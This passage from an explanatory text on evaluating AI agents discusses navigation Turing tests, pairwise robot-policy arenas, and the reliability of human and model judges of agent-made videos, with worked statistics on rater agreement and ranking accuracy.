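DeepMind's raters marked whether an agent had done what someone asked, but raters can also judge whether an agent looks like a person while doing it. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed that a machine passes a test of intelligence if a judge who converses with it and with a person cannot tell which is which. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu et al., 2021) adapted this test to moving around in a video game. Raters watched two short videos and judged which player was human.

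### The agents, the raters and the questions

The task used a commercial team-combat game with the fighting switched off. Players had to get from a starting island to a marked spot on a map about 500 metres long. Unlike the BASALT tasks, it is easy to score. The agents earned reward for approaching and reaching the target, and lost reward for every step and for falling off the map.

Devlin and colleagues trained two agents on this reward. The symbolic agent received a few numbers, such as the direction and distance of the target. The hybrid agent also received a 32-by-32 image showing how far away things were. Both learned to reach the target reliably, and the hybrid agent did so about 10 percent faster.

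Seven people who knew the map recorded the human videos. They had to end each recording by hand, so their characters stood still for a moment at the end. A rater could have spotted the human from that pause alone, so the researchers cut the last one to three seconds of every human video.

The raters were 60 Microsoft employees in two groups of 30, and everyone in a group saw the same ten pairs of videos. In six pairs, one video showed a human player and the other showed an agent, which was the hybrid agent for the first group and the symbolic agent for the second. The other four pairs compared the two agents. For each pair, raters said which video was more likely to show a human player, explained why, and rated their certainty from 1 (extremely certain) to 5 (extremely uncertain).

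### Accuracy, confidence and agreement

| | First group (human and hybrid) | Second group (human and symbolic) |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the human player | 84% | 77% |
| Average certainty rating (lower is surer) | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Judged hybrid more human than symbolic | 78% | 62% |

Devlin and colleagues don't report kappa or a similar measure of agreement, but their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. If all six human–agent pairs were equally hard, two raters in the first group would agree 73 percent of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), and two in the second group 65 percent. Since chance agreement is 50 percent, the kappas would be about 0.46 and 0.29. Agreement would be higher if some pairs were easier than others. Individual raters were wrong about one time in five, but the majority picked the human in all twelve pairs.

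The results don't fit a single scale of human-likeness. Raters picked a human over the hybrid agent at odds of about 5 to 1. Averaged over both groups, they picked the hybrid agent over the symbolic one 70 percent of the time, or at odds of 2.3 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they should have picked a human over the symbolic agent at odds of about 12 to 1, or 92 percent of the time, but they did so only 77 percent of the time.

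Six pairs per group is a small sample, so a few unusual videos could be responsible. Exposure could also be responsible, because the hybrid agent appeared in all ten of the first group's pairs and the symbolic agent in all ten of the second group's. Raters were more likely to choose either agent as the more human one if they had seen more of it. Devlin and colleagues consider exposure or anchoring a possible cause, since they had matched the agents' videos across the two groups. If they are right, an agent's score for human-likeness depends partly on what else its raters have watched.

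### Classifiers in place of raters

Paying raters every time an agent changes is expensive, so Devlin and colleagues trained six neural networks to replace them. The networks learned to label 100 human recordings and 198 agent recordings as "human" or "agent", without using raters' answers. The researchers then tested them on the videos the raters had seen, which came from different players and agent versions than the training recordings.

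The rank correlation in this table compares, for each pair, how strongly raters favoured the majority's choice with how strongly the network favoured its own.

| What the network received | Matched the majority, human and agent | Rank correlation, human and agent | Matched the majority, hybrid and symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, one at a time | 85% | 0.36 | 48% |
| Positions, in sequence | 85% | 0.17 | 40% |
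| Video frames, one at a time | 63% | −0.04 | 23% |
| Video frames, in sequence | 77% | 0.22 | 43% |
| Overhead drawing of the route | 58% | 0.22 | 53% |
| Whole video squeezed into one image | 72% | −0.01 | 48% |

The best networks identified the human about as often as a single rater did. But no network did meaningfully better than chance at predicting which of the two agents people would judge more human-like, and every rank correlation on those pairs was negative. With only eight such pairs, the exact figures mean little.

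The training labels probably explain much of this failure. Both agents had the same label, "agent", so training did not reward a network for learning which of them looked more human. Developers need that comparison when they are trying to improve an agent.

The researchers had expected the networks that received video to work best, since raters watched video. They suspect that these networks memorised details of a small training set. The networks that received only positions may have identified the human from patterns that no rater noticed. Devlin and colleagues also advise against training agents to score well on these networks, because an agent could learn to exploit a fixed classifier's mistakes.

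### An agent that passed

Two years later, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, built an agent that raters could not reliably tell from a person. They had noticed that the earlier agents swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved too slowly. They gave the hybrid agent a small penalty for each fault and let it turn by six angles to each side instead of three. After training, all three agents took about 12 seconds on average to reach the target, so differences in skill could not explain differences in how human they looked.

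The raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each saw six pairs of a human and an agent:

| Agent | Raters | Median share of correct answers | Median certainty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 83% | 2.17 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 83% | 1.92 |
| New agent | 92 | 50% | 2.17 |

An agent passed if the 95 percent confidence interval for the median included 50 percent, the result expected from guessing. Only the new agent passed. The rule is fairly lenient, because having fewer raters widens the interval and makes passing easier. The researchers checked for this by repeating the calculation with subsets of 50 of the 92 raters, and the agent still passed every time.

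The choice of videos is a bigger limitation. All 92 raters saw the same six pairs, although the researchers had recorded the agent 100 times. Adding raters makes the result for those six pairs more precise but doesn't show how people would judge the other recordings. Showing different raters different videos would have tested the agent more broadly without more raters.

Raters' confidence was a poor predictor of their accuracy. They did no better than guessing on the new agent and were usually right about the symbolic agent, but they were equally confident about both. The symbolic agent's videos averaged only 8 seconds, compared with 15 for the hybrid agent's, which may have lowered raters' confidence.

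### The cues raters used

Two of the researchers sorted 395 of the raters' written reasons into categories, starting from a list based on *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation* (Zuniga, Milani and colleagues, 2022). Both labelled the same quarter of the sample, and their agreement had an average kappa of 0.78.

Raters most often mentioned how smoothly the player moved, how it responded to its surroundings and whether it seemed to be heading for a goal. Smoothness made up about 40 percent of the remarks about players they judged human-like and 49 percent of those about players they did not. Raters mentioned collisions less often. Pauses had no separate category, and the researchers had again cut the end of the human videos, where the player stood still.

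Raters often used the same cue in opposite ways. Those who usually identified the human correctly tended to describe human movement as smooth. Less accurate raters more often took smoothness as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly. One rater thought people bump into walls and readjust when they get distracted. The videos may explain some of this difference, since most of the less accurate raters must have been in the group that saw the new, smoother agent.

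*Navigates Like Me* reports no relationship between accuracy and familiarity with games, which is slightly too strong. Raters who knew this particular game better showed no sign of being more accurate. But in all three groups, raters who knew action games better were more accurate, by 3 to 6 percentage points for each step up the familiarity scale. None of these results is significant alone, but together they would be this strong only about 4 percent of the time if familiarity with action games made no difference. This calculation is rough and was made after the fact, but it suggests a small benefit that a larger study could test.

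It is also unclear how the raters interpreted the question. The form asked which player moved more like a human "would in the real world". One rater took this literally and objected to a jump that would have injured a real person. Others judged whether a person seemed to be controlling the player. In a sample of 53 reasons, 11 clearly concerned how people play video games, only 2 clearly concerned real movement, and 40 could have meant either. For example, moving sideways to dodge looks human if the rater is thinking of gamers but strange if the rater is thinking of pedestrians. The researchers suspect that their questions about gaming experience, which came first, had made raters think of games.

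### Looking human and doing the task well

Passing a Turing test shows that people think a machine behaves like a person, not that it behaves intelligently. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement learning, gives the example of a chess program that might need to make deliberate mistakes to pass, because its strength would otherwise reveal that it is a machine.

An agent can succeed at navigation and still look mechanical. The symbolic and hybrid agents reached the target as dependably as the new one, but raters could usually tell they weren't human. It is also easy to find human play that fails at the task. In one BASALT recording, the player makes stone tools and plays ordinary Minecraft instead of looking for a cave, so an agent that copied this player perfectly would look entirely human and still fail.

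BEDD's raters judged which player seemed more human-like and which was better overall. Milani and colleagues did not publish how often the two answers matched, but anyone can calculate this from the released data. The calculation should leave out comparisons involving the two human players, because they probably won on both questions most of the time, which would make the two qualities seem more closely linked than they are among programs.

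Even a strong link among programs between raters' answers about human-likeness and about the task would be hard to interpret, because a single overall impression could have determined both answers. One rater complained that the losing player "did nothing and still behaved like a bot", treating failure and looking mechanical as the same fault. Asking one group of raters about human-likeness and another about the task would prevent a rater's answer to one question from influencing the other.

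Goecks and colleagues report that KAIROS, which won the 2021 contest, also received the award for the most human-like agent. This is only one case of the two judgments agreeing, and most of the other agents did poorly at the tasks.

How closely human-likeness tracks skill at the task also depends on which human the rater has in mind. BEDD's form didn't specify whether raters should picture a novice or an expert, or whether an agent should seem like a character controlled by a person or like a person in the real world. A novice may put a fence in the wrong place and spend a minute removing it, so a clumsy agent can score well for human-likeness if raters picture a novice. If they picture an expert, human-likeness comes much closer to doing the task well. Raters in the 2023 navigation study were told to assume a competent player who knew the map.

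The best question to ask judges depends on what the agent is for. A studio that uses agents to test a new level may want them to make the mistakes that real players make, while a studio that wants believable characters needs realistic movement. The BASALT task descriptions don't require the agent to look human, so "better overall" is the more relevant question for those tasks.

### Whether raters can still tell

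Raters spotted the agents trained only to reach the target, but agents designed to look human can now fool raters at least some of the time. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) describes a Turing test of agents on four tasks and a second test in which evaluators compared the agents' human-likeness. The paper concludes that its best agent can convincingly fool people. The two tests ranked the agents in the same order except for one swapped pair. This suggests that the evaluators judged consistently, but it isn't evidence that the more human-looking agents were better at the tasks.

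In 2026, *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* followed much the same design with 22 evaluators. Each tried to pick out the human in 24 pairs of videos and judged which of two agents looked more human in another 21. The researchers recorded 25 attempts per agent on each task, scored them on a combination of success and human-likeness, and drew the videos at random from the top five. The evaluators therefore saw only the highest-scoring fifth of each agent's attempts, so the test probably overstates how often a typical attempt would pass for human. The agents can still be compared with each other because the researchers selected every agent's videos this way.

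All these raters could only watch. A person playing the game could step into an agent's path and see how it reacts, which is closer to Turing's original test and probably harder for the agent to pass. However, *Navigates Like Me* notes that in earlier research, when judges also had to play, some concentrated on the game and others on spotting the machine, which made their verdicts unreliable.

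## RoboArena's pairwise comparisons of robot policies

All the tests described so far took place in simulation, where software can start two agents from exactly the same situation. Physical robots cannot be reset this precisely, because a person has to put objects back by hand, the light changes during the day, and robots of the same model differ slightly. Robotics laboratories usually deal with this by fixing a short list of tasks and keeping conditions as constant as they can. In RoboArena, by Atreya and colleagues, evaluators at seven universities instead chose their own tasks and surroundings, and kept conditions the same only within each pair of attempts.

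Roboticists call an agent that controls a robot a policy. The seven policies in the study all controlled the same kind of robot arm, a Franka with a gripper and several cameras, mounted on a movable table. Each policy took camera images and a written instruction and produced the arm's next movements.

### One comparison, step by step

1. The evaluator asks a central server for two agents. The server picks them at random and does not name them.
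2. The evaluator arranges some objects and writes an instruction, such as to put the paper into the shredder.
3. The first agent tries the task until it finishes or runs out of time.
4. The evaluator restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the second agent.
5. The evaluator gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, says which agent was better and writes down why.

The agents run on remote servers, which receive the camera images and send back movements, so a laboratory needs only a robot and an ordinary computer to take part. For each comparison they run, evaluators earn a credit they can use for one comparison involving their own agent. Before a new agent joins the pool, a trained evaluator tests it, ready to stop the robot if it moves dangerously.

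### What hiding the names prevents

Atreya and colleagues call this procedure double-blind. Evaluators don't know which agents they are running, so they can't favor their own laboratory's entry or a famous one. Because the server chooses the pairs, they also can't pick weak opponents.

The blinding is incomplete, however. In the 2025 design, evaluators received the internet addresses of the two agents' servers before choosing the task. Atreya and colleagues expected laboratories to host their own entries, so an evaluator might recognise an address. Evaluators can also recognise an agent by its behaviour. For example, the weakest of the seven often did nothing.

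Even perfect blinding would not stop evaluators from choosing tasks that suit their own agent. A laboratory that had trained its agent to fold towels could ask every pair of agents to fold towels, without knowing which pairs included its own. If it judged each pair honestly, its comparisons would still mostly measure how well agents fold towels.

The protocol also lets evaluators decide what makes one attempt better. In 11 percent of comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores, which were either equal or higher for the other agent. In one case, both agents picked up a cup that they were supposed to push. The evaluator preferred the one that then returned to its starting position, because the other kept grabbing at the cup. Another evaluator preferred an agent that put an object down right next to a bowl, because that seemed more natural. These reasons are sensible,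 but a different evaluator might have cared more about speed. Atreya and colleagues do not report how often two evaluators would agree.

They also left deliberate cheating for later work. In June, Pertsch (2026) reported in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers had seen some evidence of manipulation and had taken steps against it. According to a robotics researcher's blog post, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered as evaluators but often did not complete their assigned comparisons.

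The damage from unfinished comparisons depends on which ones are missing. Suppose an agent would win 50 of 100 comparisons, but its own team runs them all and abandons half of the losses. The record then shows 50 wins and 25 losses, a win rate of 67 percent, although every submitted verdict is true. A server could prevent this by counting abandoned comparisons or by never assigning evaluators their own agent.

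### Why different tasks cause trouble for Bradley-Terry

The plain Bradley-Terry model assumes that all comparisons are made under equal conditions, which fails in two ways when evaluators choose the tasks. If a task is so easy that both agents succeed, or so hard that both fail, the result is little evidence of which is better. Agents can also be good at different things. The strongest agent in the study won all of its comparisons on sorting tasks, while the others won 33 percent of theirs. On picking up and placing objects, it won 55 percent and the others won 46 percent, and on one other kind of task its win rate was ten points below theirs.

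Atreya and colleagues therefore extended the model. They assumed that each comparison belongs to one of several hidden kinds of task, numbered t, and that

P(A preferred to B) = Σₜ νₜ · σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τₜ) · [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,t − τₜ)]

where

- θ_A is agent A's general ability
- τₜ is the difficulty of tasks of kind t
- ψ_A,t is how much better or worse A is at that kind of task than its general ability suggests
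- νₜ is the share of comparisons that are of kind t
- σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability

In words, A wins when it manages the task and B doesn't, and the formula averages the chance of this over all kinds of task. Suppose A has an ability of 1 and B an ability of 0, but B has a bonus of 2 on tasks involving cloth:

| | Easy (τ = −4) | Medium (τ = 0.5) | Hard (τ = 5) | Cloth (τ = 0.5) |
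|---|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 99.3% | 62% | 1.8% | 62% |
| B succeeds | 98.2% | 38% | 0.7% | 82% |
| Only A succeeds | 1.8% | 39% | 1.8% | 11% |
| Only B succeeds | 0.7% | 14% | 0.7% | 31% |

On medium tasks, exactly one agent succeeds in more than half of the comparisons, and it is usually A. On easy and hard tasks, only one agent succeeds in about 1 in 40 comparisons. If evaluators have to pick a winner on those tasks, they will mostly decide on small differences, and plain Bradley-Terry will make the agents look closer than they are. On cloth tasks, B usually wins. If half of the tasks are medium and half involve cloth, A alone succeeds 25 percent of the time and B alone 23 percent. Plain Bradley-Terry would rate the two as nearly equal, even though A is clearly better at medium tasks and B at cloth tasks.

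The extended model has weaknesses of its own. It explains a preference as one success and one failure, although evaluators often preferred one of two successes because it was quicker or more confident. (A version in the appendix adds ties, but that doesn't solve this problem.)

The hidden kinds also don't necessarily correspond to real categories, such as tasks involving towels. The fitting procedure repeatedly estimates which kind each comparison belonged to and then adjusts the abilities and difficulties to match. It uses only the names of the two agents and the result, not the instruction. With the default of 60 kinds and seven agents, it estimates more than 500 numbers from the wins, losses and ties of just 21 pairs of agents, though penalties on large values keep the estimates under control. Sorting the comparisons by their instructions is a better way to find out how agents do on towels.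 Atreya and colleagues did this separately with a vision-language model, which agreed with a human expert on about 95 percent of 448 samples.

### Checking the ranking against every agent on every task

The study collected 612 comparisons. After each one, the evaluator also ran the other five agents on the same task and scored their progress. All seven agents therefore attempted every task, for a total of 4,284 episodes. Atreya and colleagues used each agent's average progress in these episodes as the reference and checked how closely methods that require less testing could match it.

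One of the methods that required less work was a conventional evaluation from earlier research, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 episodes per agent. The others used only the two attempts in each of the 612 comparisons.

| Method | Correlation with the reference | Ranking error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional evaluation | 0.69 | 13 |
| Comparisons, Elo | 0.90 | 5.7 |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley-Terry | 0.97 | 2.7 |
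| Comparisons, extended model | 0.98 | 1.8 |
| Average progress in the compared attempts | 0.98 | 1.1 |

The ranking error gives more weight to mistakes between agents whose reference scores are far apart. Each agent's error is the largest gap between its reference score and that of any agent the method ranks in the wrong order relative to it. The ranking error is the average of these gaps over all agents.

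The extended model barely improved on plain Bradley-Terry. Differences between tasks can skew the plain model's results, but in this study they mostly averaged out over 612 comparisons. Elo did worse, probably because it gives more weight to recent comparisons.

The gap between RoboArena and conventional evaluation is much larger, but seven agents are a small sample. Rough 95 percent intervals for the correlations are 0.87 to nearly 1 for the extended model and about −0.1 to 0.95 for conventional evaluation.

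The test also favoured RoboArena. The reference came from the same tasks and evaluators as the comparisons, and 1,224 of its 4,284 episodes, or 29 percent, were attempts used in those comparisons. The conventional evaluation used different tasks, so its lower correlation may partly reflect what those tasks required. The method based on average progress had a further advantage because the reference was also an average of progress scores. A fairer test would rank the agents using comparisons from four of the universities and check that ranking against all the episodes from the other three.

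The study gives good evidence that evaluators don't need to run every agent on every task. Atreya and colleagues re-ranked the agents using random subsets of the data and found that the ranking was already accurate after about 100 comparisons (200 episodes, or about 29 per agent), although more comparisons continued to improve it. The conventional evaluation's ranking stabilized about as quickly but was less accurate.

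Other researchers have since used RoboArena's leaderboard as a reference. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* describes an automatic test that replaces the physical robot with generated video, and reports a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard across eight agents. With a correlation this high, the test also reproduces any errors or manipulation in the leaderboard.

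### RoboColosseum's open track

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, criticise evaluation networks that depend on students and volunteers, because people with other research to do are hard to rely on for long. They also object that RoboArena covers only one type of robot, and that its open-ended design makes it hard to change one factor, such as camera angle, while holding the rest constant. Atreya and colleagues had listed both limitations themselves.

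For their own system, Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators and used four robots: a cheap small arm, the Franka arm, a two-armed robot and a humanoid. In September and October 2026, they tested five agents built for robots and three general-purpose AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7).

The Open Track works much like RoboArena. Operators made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, homes and factories, each on a task of their own choosing. They could call a tie, and they also rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The main ranking uses neither their preferences nor their progress scores. It uses only whether each agent succeeded, with

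P(agent succeeds) = σ(θ − β)

where θ is the agent's ability and β the difficulty of that particular task. Two attempts are too few to estimate β, so the model starts from the typical difficulty of tasks with the same rating and adjusts it to fit the results. If both agents succeed, the estimate of β goes down. If both fail, it goes up.

Using operators' difficulty ratings is more transparent than inferring hidden task types from wins and losses. Success rates fell as the ratings rose, from 30.7 percent for tasks rated 1–4 to 0.4 percent for those rated 9 or 10. But the operators recorded the rating together with their verdict. If they chose it after watching, two failures may have made an ordinary task seem hard. The model would then attribute part of weak agents' failures to task difficulty, which would shrink the gap between them and stronger agents.

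Ranking agents by success also wastes much of the data, because no agent succeeded more than 13 percent of the time in any category of task. If two agents each independently succeed 10 percent of the time, both fail in 81 percent of comparisons and exactly one succeeds in only 18 percent. Progress scores distinguish agents more often. One agent made more progress than the other in 659 (73 percent) of the 901 comparisons between a general-purpose model and an agent built for robots.

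In those comparisons, Claude Opus 5.5 made 12 percentage points more progress on average than its specialised opponents and GPT-6 Astra made 11 points more, while Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less. Operators did not see the agents' names, but they may have known which type they were watching, because the general-purpose models had to contact a remote service before every movement and acted much more slowly.

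### A controlled track with fixed tasks

RoboColosseum's second track restores the control that RoboArena gave up. It has 20 fixed tasks, five for each robot. People recorded 100 demonstrations of each task by operating the robot remotely, and all five specialised agents trained on the same recordings. Each agent then attempted each task 25 times, and operators recorded whether it succeeded and what share of the task's criteria it met. For example, the criteria for putting a cube in a drawer were to lift the cube, bring it to the drawer, place it inside and close the drawer.

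The list of criteria was most useful on the humanoid. No agent completed any of the humanoid's five tasks, so success rates could not distinguish the agents, but their average progress ranged from 13.3 to 23.2 percent.

The two tracks ranked the agents very differently. π0.5 came last of the five on the Franka arm in the Open Track but first in the controlled track, with an 84 percent success rate. The rank correlation between the tracks was −0.20 for the small arm, −0.40 for the Franka and 0.20 for the two-armed robot. With only five agents, chance could easily produce figures like these even if the true correlation were moderately positive. The tracks also used different tasks and differently trained versions of the agents, so a disagreement doesn't mean either ranking is wrong. Still, a laboratory that intends to train an agent on its own task has little reason to choose that agent by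 its Open Track rank.

### Choosing which agents to compare

RoboArena paired its agents at random. After an initial round of comparisons, RoboColosseum instead favours pairs whose results are still uncertain, as BEDD's software did. The chance of choosing a pair is proportional to

√(V / n) − √(V / (n + 1))

where n is the number of times the pair has met and V is the estimated variance of its results. This is the amount by which one more comparison should reduce the uncertainty. If V is the same for both, a pair that has met four times is about 100 times as likely to come up as one that has met 100 times.

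Nguyen and colleagues measured the benefit as the share of agent pairs that a ranking from part of the data put in the same order as the ranking from all the data. With this method of choosing pairs, agreement reached about 90 percent after 400 to 500 comparisons, whereas choosing pairs uniformly took roughly 1,000. Both figures are well above the 100 comparisons that RoboArena needed for an accurate ranking. The studies measured accuracy differently, and RoboColosseum also had to rank agents on several robots using data with few successes.

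In a separate test with random subsets of the data, average agreement with the full ranking reached 90 percent at about 1,123 comparisons and 95 percent at about 4,755. The second figure is less informative because a subset of that size contains 83 percent of the data used to produce the full ranking.

In a stricter test, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two halves with no comparisons in common and ranked the agents separately in each. The two rankings agreed on the order of about 85 percent of the pairs of agents for the Franka and the two-armed robot, but only 59 percent for the small arm. Two random rankings would agree on about 50 percent.

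## Rater agreement and model judges in tests of video-making agents

*TIMELINE-BENCH* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026) measures how often two people agree about the same pair of attempts by video-editing agents, which neither BEDD nor RoboArena does. Agreement was barely better than chance, yet the agents' scores were fairly stable.

The 16 agents were AI models with software that let them run commands or control a computer. Each received raw footage and written instructions for 56 editing jobs, such as cutting a sixty-second commercial from about four hours of material. They delivered 863 videos in 896 attempts, and 43 professional video editors judged the results.

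These editors saw only the finished video, so they could not tell how the agent had made it. BASALT raters watched recordings of an agent's actions and could see it wander, hesitate or damage a fence.

The editors compared each agent's video with a professional's edit of the same footage, never with another agent's video. Because all agents were compared with the same professional edit on each job, the researchers did not need a rating model such as TrueSkill. An agent's score is its win-or-tie rate, the share of judgments in which an editor preferred the agent's video or had no meaningful preference.

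Editors saw the two videos in random order beside one line about the project's audience and purpose. They had to play both to the end at normal speed with sound before answering, so they could not skip through them as BEDD's raters probably did. Three editors judged each pair, producing 2,582 usable judgments. They preferred the professional's edit in 83.5 percent of these and the agent's in 11.1 percent, and had no preference in the rest. The agents' win-or-tie rates ranged from 4.0 to 24.4 percent.

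### Low agreement and stable scores

Krippendorff's alpha for these judgments was only 0.103, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This doesn't mean that editors usually gave different answers. Two people who each picked the professional's edit 83.5 percent of the time, without watching either video, would agree on about 71 percent of pairs. An alpha of 0.10 corresponds to roughly 74 percent. (The conversion is approximate, because the researchers used a version of alpha that puts the answers in order, with "no preference" between the two others, and counts some disagreements as larger than others.)

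With agreement this low, one editor's verdict on a video is a poor guide to another's, but differences between agents can still be clear. Suppose one agent has a 24 percent chance of a win or tie on every job, whichever editor is judging, and another has a 4 percent chance. Editors would agree about videos by the same agent no more often than expected by chance, and alpha for the two agents' videos pooled would be only about 0.08. But with about 160 judgments each, as in this study, chance would move the first agent's rate by about three points and the second's by less than two, far less than the 20-point gap between them.

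The editors may have disagreed on individual videos because they based their preferences more on strengths such as polish than on faults. Of the 1,101 notes in which they explained a preference for the professional's edit, 95 percent praised something in it, most often its overall polish, and only 44 percent named a fault in the agent's edit. People can usually agree that a soundtrack cuts out, but they are less likely to agree on how much polish matters.

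A language model sorted the notes into 24 categories. A second model sorted a sample of the same notes and agreed well with the first (average kappa 0.84). Both models came from the same company, so they may make the same mistakes, though the researchers also checked the results. The same method could be applied to the written reasons in BEDD, which the published analysis examined only for tone.

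### The Spearman-Brown calculation

To estimate how reliable the scores were, Gupta and colleagues randomly picked one of the three judgments of each pair and calculated a rate for every agent from those picks. They then calculated a second set of rates from the other two judgments. They repeated this random split 3,000 times, and the two sets of rates had an average correlation of 0.70 across the 16 agents.

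This figure understates the reliability of the published scores, which use all three judgments. To correct for that, treat each rate as a true value plus an error that depends on which editors happened to judge. Let ρ₁ be the reliability of a rate based on one judgment per pair, meaning the share of its variance across agents that comes from true differences. If the variance of the first list is 1, then

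- the true differences contribute ρ₁ and the errors 1 − ρ₁
- averaging two judgments halves the error variance, so the second list has a variance of ρ₁ + (1 − ρ₁)/2, or (1 + ρ₁)/2
- the lists have only the true differences in common, so their covariance is ρ₁

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation,

r = ρ₁ √( 2 / (1 + ρ₁) )

With r at 0.70, ρ₁ is 0.632. The Spearman-Brown formula then predicts the reliability for k judgments per pair:

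ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

For three judgments, this is 3 × 0.632 / (1 + 2 × 0.632), or about 0.838. If another three editors judged every pair, their scores should correlate with the original ones at about that level. With ten editors per pair, the formula gives about 0.94.

The 0.632 is the reliability of an agent's rate when one editor judges each of its roughly 54 videos. A single verdict on a single video is far less reliable, with an alpha of 0.103.

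The estimate is also based on only 16 agents. A rough 95 percent interval for the correlation of 0.70 is 0.3 to 0.9, which would put the reliability for three judgments between about 0.5 and 0.95.

The reliability of 0.838 mostly reflects the large gaps between strong and weak agents, so it doesn't establish the order of the best ones. Six of the best agents had rates between 22.3 and 24.4 percent, and disagreement among editors alone gives each rate an error of roughly three percentage points. The reliability figure also doesn't account for chance variation in which jobs were chosen or in the single attempt each agent made at them. When the researchers allowed for the choice of jobs as well as editors, the top agent's rate of 24.4 percent had a 95 percent interval of 17.1 to 31.7 percent.

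They also left out each of the 43 editors in turn and ranked the agents again. Every new ranking had a correlation of at least 0.964 with the full one. This shows that no single editor determined the result, but the test is mild because the average editor made only about 2 percent of the judgments. A stricter test would have been to split the editors into two halves and rank the agents separately in each, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their robot sites.

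### Biases that editors share

Averaging more judgments can't remove a bias that all the editors share. The reliability calculation can't detect it either, because the bias appears in both lists of rates and the formula counts it as part of the true differences between agents.

Pacing is a possible example. The agents cut between shots 0.72 times as often as the professionals. Their win-or-tie rate fell by 6.6 points for each halving of the cutting rate below the professional's, but editors did not penalise them for cutting faster than the professional. Slow cutting may well make these videos worse, but editors may also have learned to like quick cutting more than the intended audience does. More judgments from editors would not show which explanation is right, but asking a sample of the intended viewers might.

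Editors may also have recognised some videos as machine-made and marked them down for it. A few agents left crew talk in their videos, and in one an editor could hear the command "Action!" The order of the videos had little apparent effect on the judgments. Editors preferred the agent's version 10.5 percent of the time when it came first and 11.7 percent when it came second, a difference that chance can easily explain.

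### A panel of models calibrated on the editors

Human judgments will not be available for new agents, so Gupta and colleagues also built a panel of three model judges: Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each judge scored the agent's edit and the professional's edit separately, from 1 to 10. Gemini received the video with sound, while the other two received one still frame per second and a few measurements, such as loudness and cuts per minute. The researchers put the three judges' scores on a common scale and averaged them.

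The researchers passed an agent's edit only if the model judges scored it higher than the professional's by a set margin. They chose the margin for each of four groups of jobs so that about as many edits passed as people had judged to win or tie. All four margins were positive, so if an edit had only needed to score at least as high as the professional's, more agent edits would have passed than people had judged to win or tie. For short portrait-format videos, an agent's edit had to beat the professional's by 1.54 standard deviations, or about 1.5 to 2.3 points on the ten-point scale, to count as equally good.

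The margins make the overall pass rate match people's verdicts, so the match is not evidence that the judges are accurate. A better test is whether they rank the agents correctly. When the researchers set the margins without an agent's own human judgments, the share of jobs it completed had a correlation of 0.93 with its human win-or-tie rate across the 16 agents. Completing a job also required passing checks of format and instructions. The correlation is about as high as could be expected, because if the reliability of the human rates is 0.838, even a perfect measure of the agents' true rates would be expected to reach only √0.838, or about 0.92.

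On individual videos, the panel agreed with the majority of editors at a kappa of 0.15. This is poor agreement, but a single editor did no better, agreeing with the majority of the others at 0.14. The panel was therefore about as good as one additional editor, who would add little to the judgment of a single video. Gupta and colleagues describe the test as valid for agents but not for individual edits.

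### How often model judges pick the same winner

*VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write code to produce a whole video, including the sound. Nine agents had an hour for each of 239 tasks, such as making an animated lesson or reconstructing a classic game level. People then compared two agents' videos for the same task. They saw the full instructions and could choose a winner, call a tie or call both videos bad.

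Three model judges scored every playable video from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Two were Gemini models that watched with sound. The third was a pair of models: GPT-5.6 Sol looked at still frames and a Qwen model handled the audio. The table covers pairs in which people chose a winner. The third column leaves out pairs that the judge scored as equal, and the fourth shows the agreement if a coin toss settled those pairs.

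| Judge | Scored as equal | Agreement on the rest | Agreement with coin tosses | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 70.5% | 67% | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46% | 73.3% | 63% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen | 14% | 69.6% | 67% | 0.90 |
| Average of the three | 6% | 73.3% | 72% | 0.98 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash gave both items the same score in almost half of the pairs, which is the only reason it looks like the best single judge in the third column. Averaging all three sets of scores worked better because it left few ties without losing accuracy.

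The study was fairly small. Its published win rates and intervals are consistent with 214 comparisons that had a winner, so the average model judge's 73.3 percent agreement rate has a margin of error of about six points either way. Diao and colleagues don't report how often two people chose the same winner, so it is unclear how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the model judges' errors.

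The judges were more dependable when their scores were far apart. Agreement was 63 percent when the average scores differed by less than 0.2 and 86 percent when they differed by at least 0.5. Small gaps are also weak evidence of a difference in quality. When the researchers re-encoded 30 videos without changing their content, a judge scored the copies 0.12 points higher on average than the originals.

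Model judges also failed to recognise pairs in which both videos were poor. When people rated both videos bad, the judges' scores averaged 3.81, almost the same as the 3.83 for pairs with a winner. Only 4 percent of the pairs rated bad by people had both scores below 3.5. A developer could use such scores to choose the better of two videos, but not to decide whether either is good enough to publish.

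Pass rates depended just as much on the judge. The agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 met every core requirement on 93 percent of tasks according to Gemini 3.8 Flash, 84 percent according to Gemini 4 Argon and 52 percent according to GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen. Tasks had 54 requirements on average, most of them core, and an agent that missed one core requirement failed the task, so judging each requirement slightly more strictly could lower the pass rate a great deal.

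### Favouritism and missed defects

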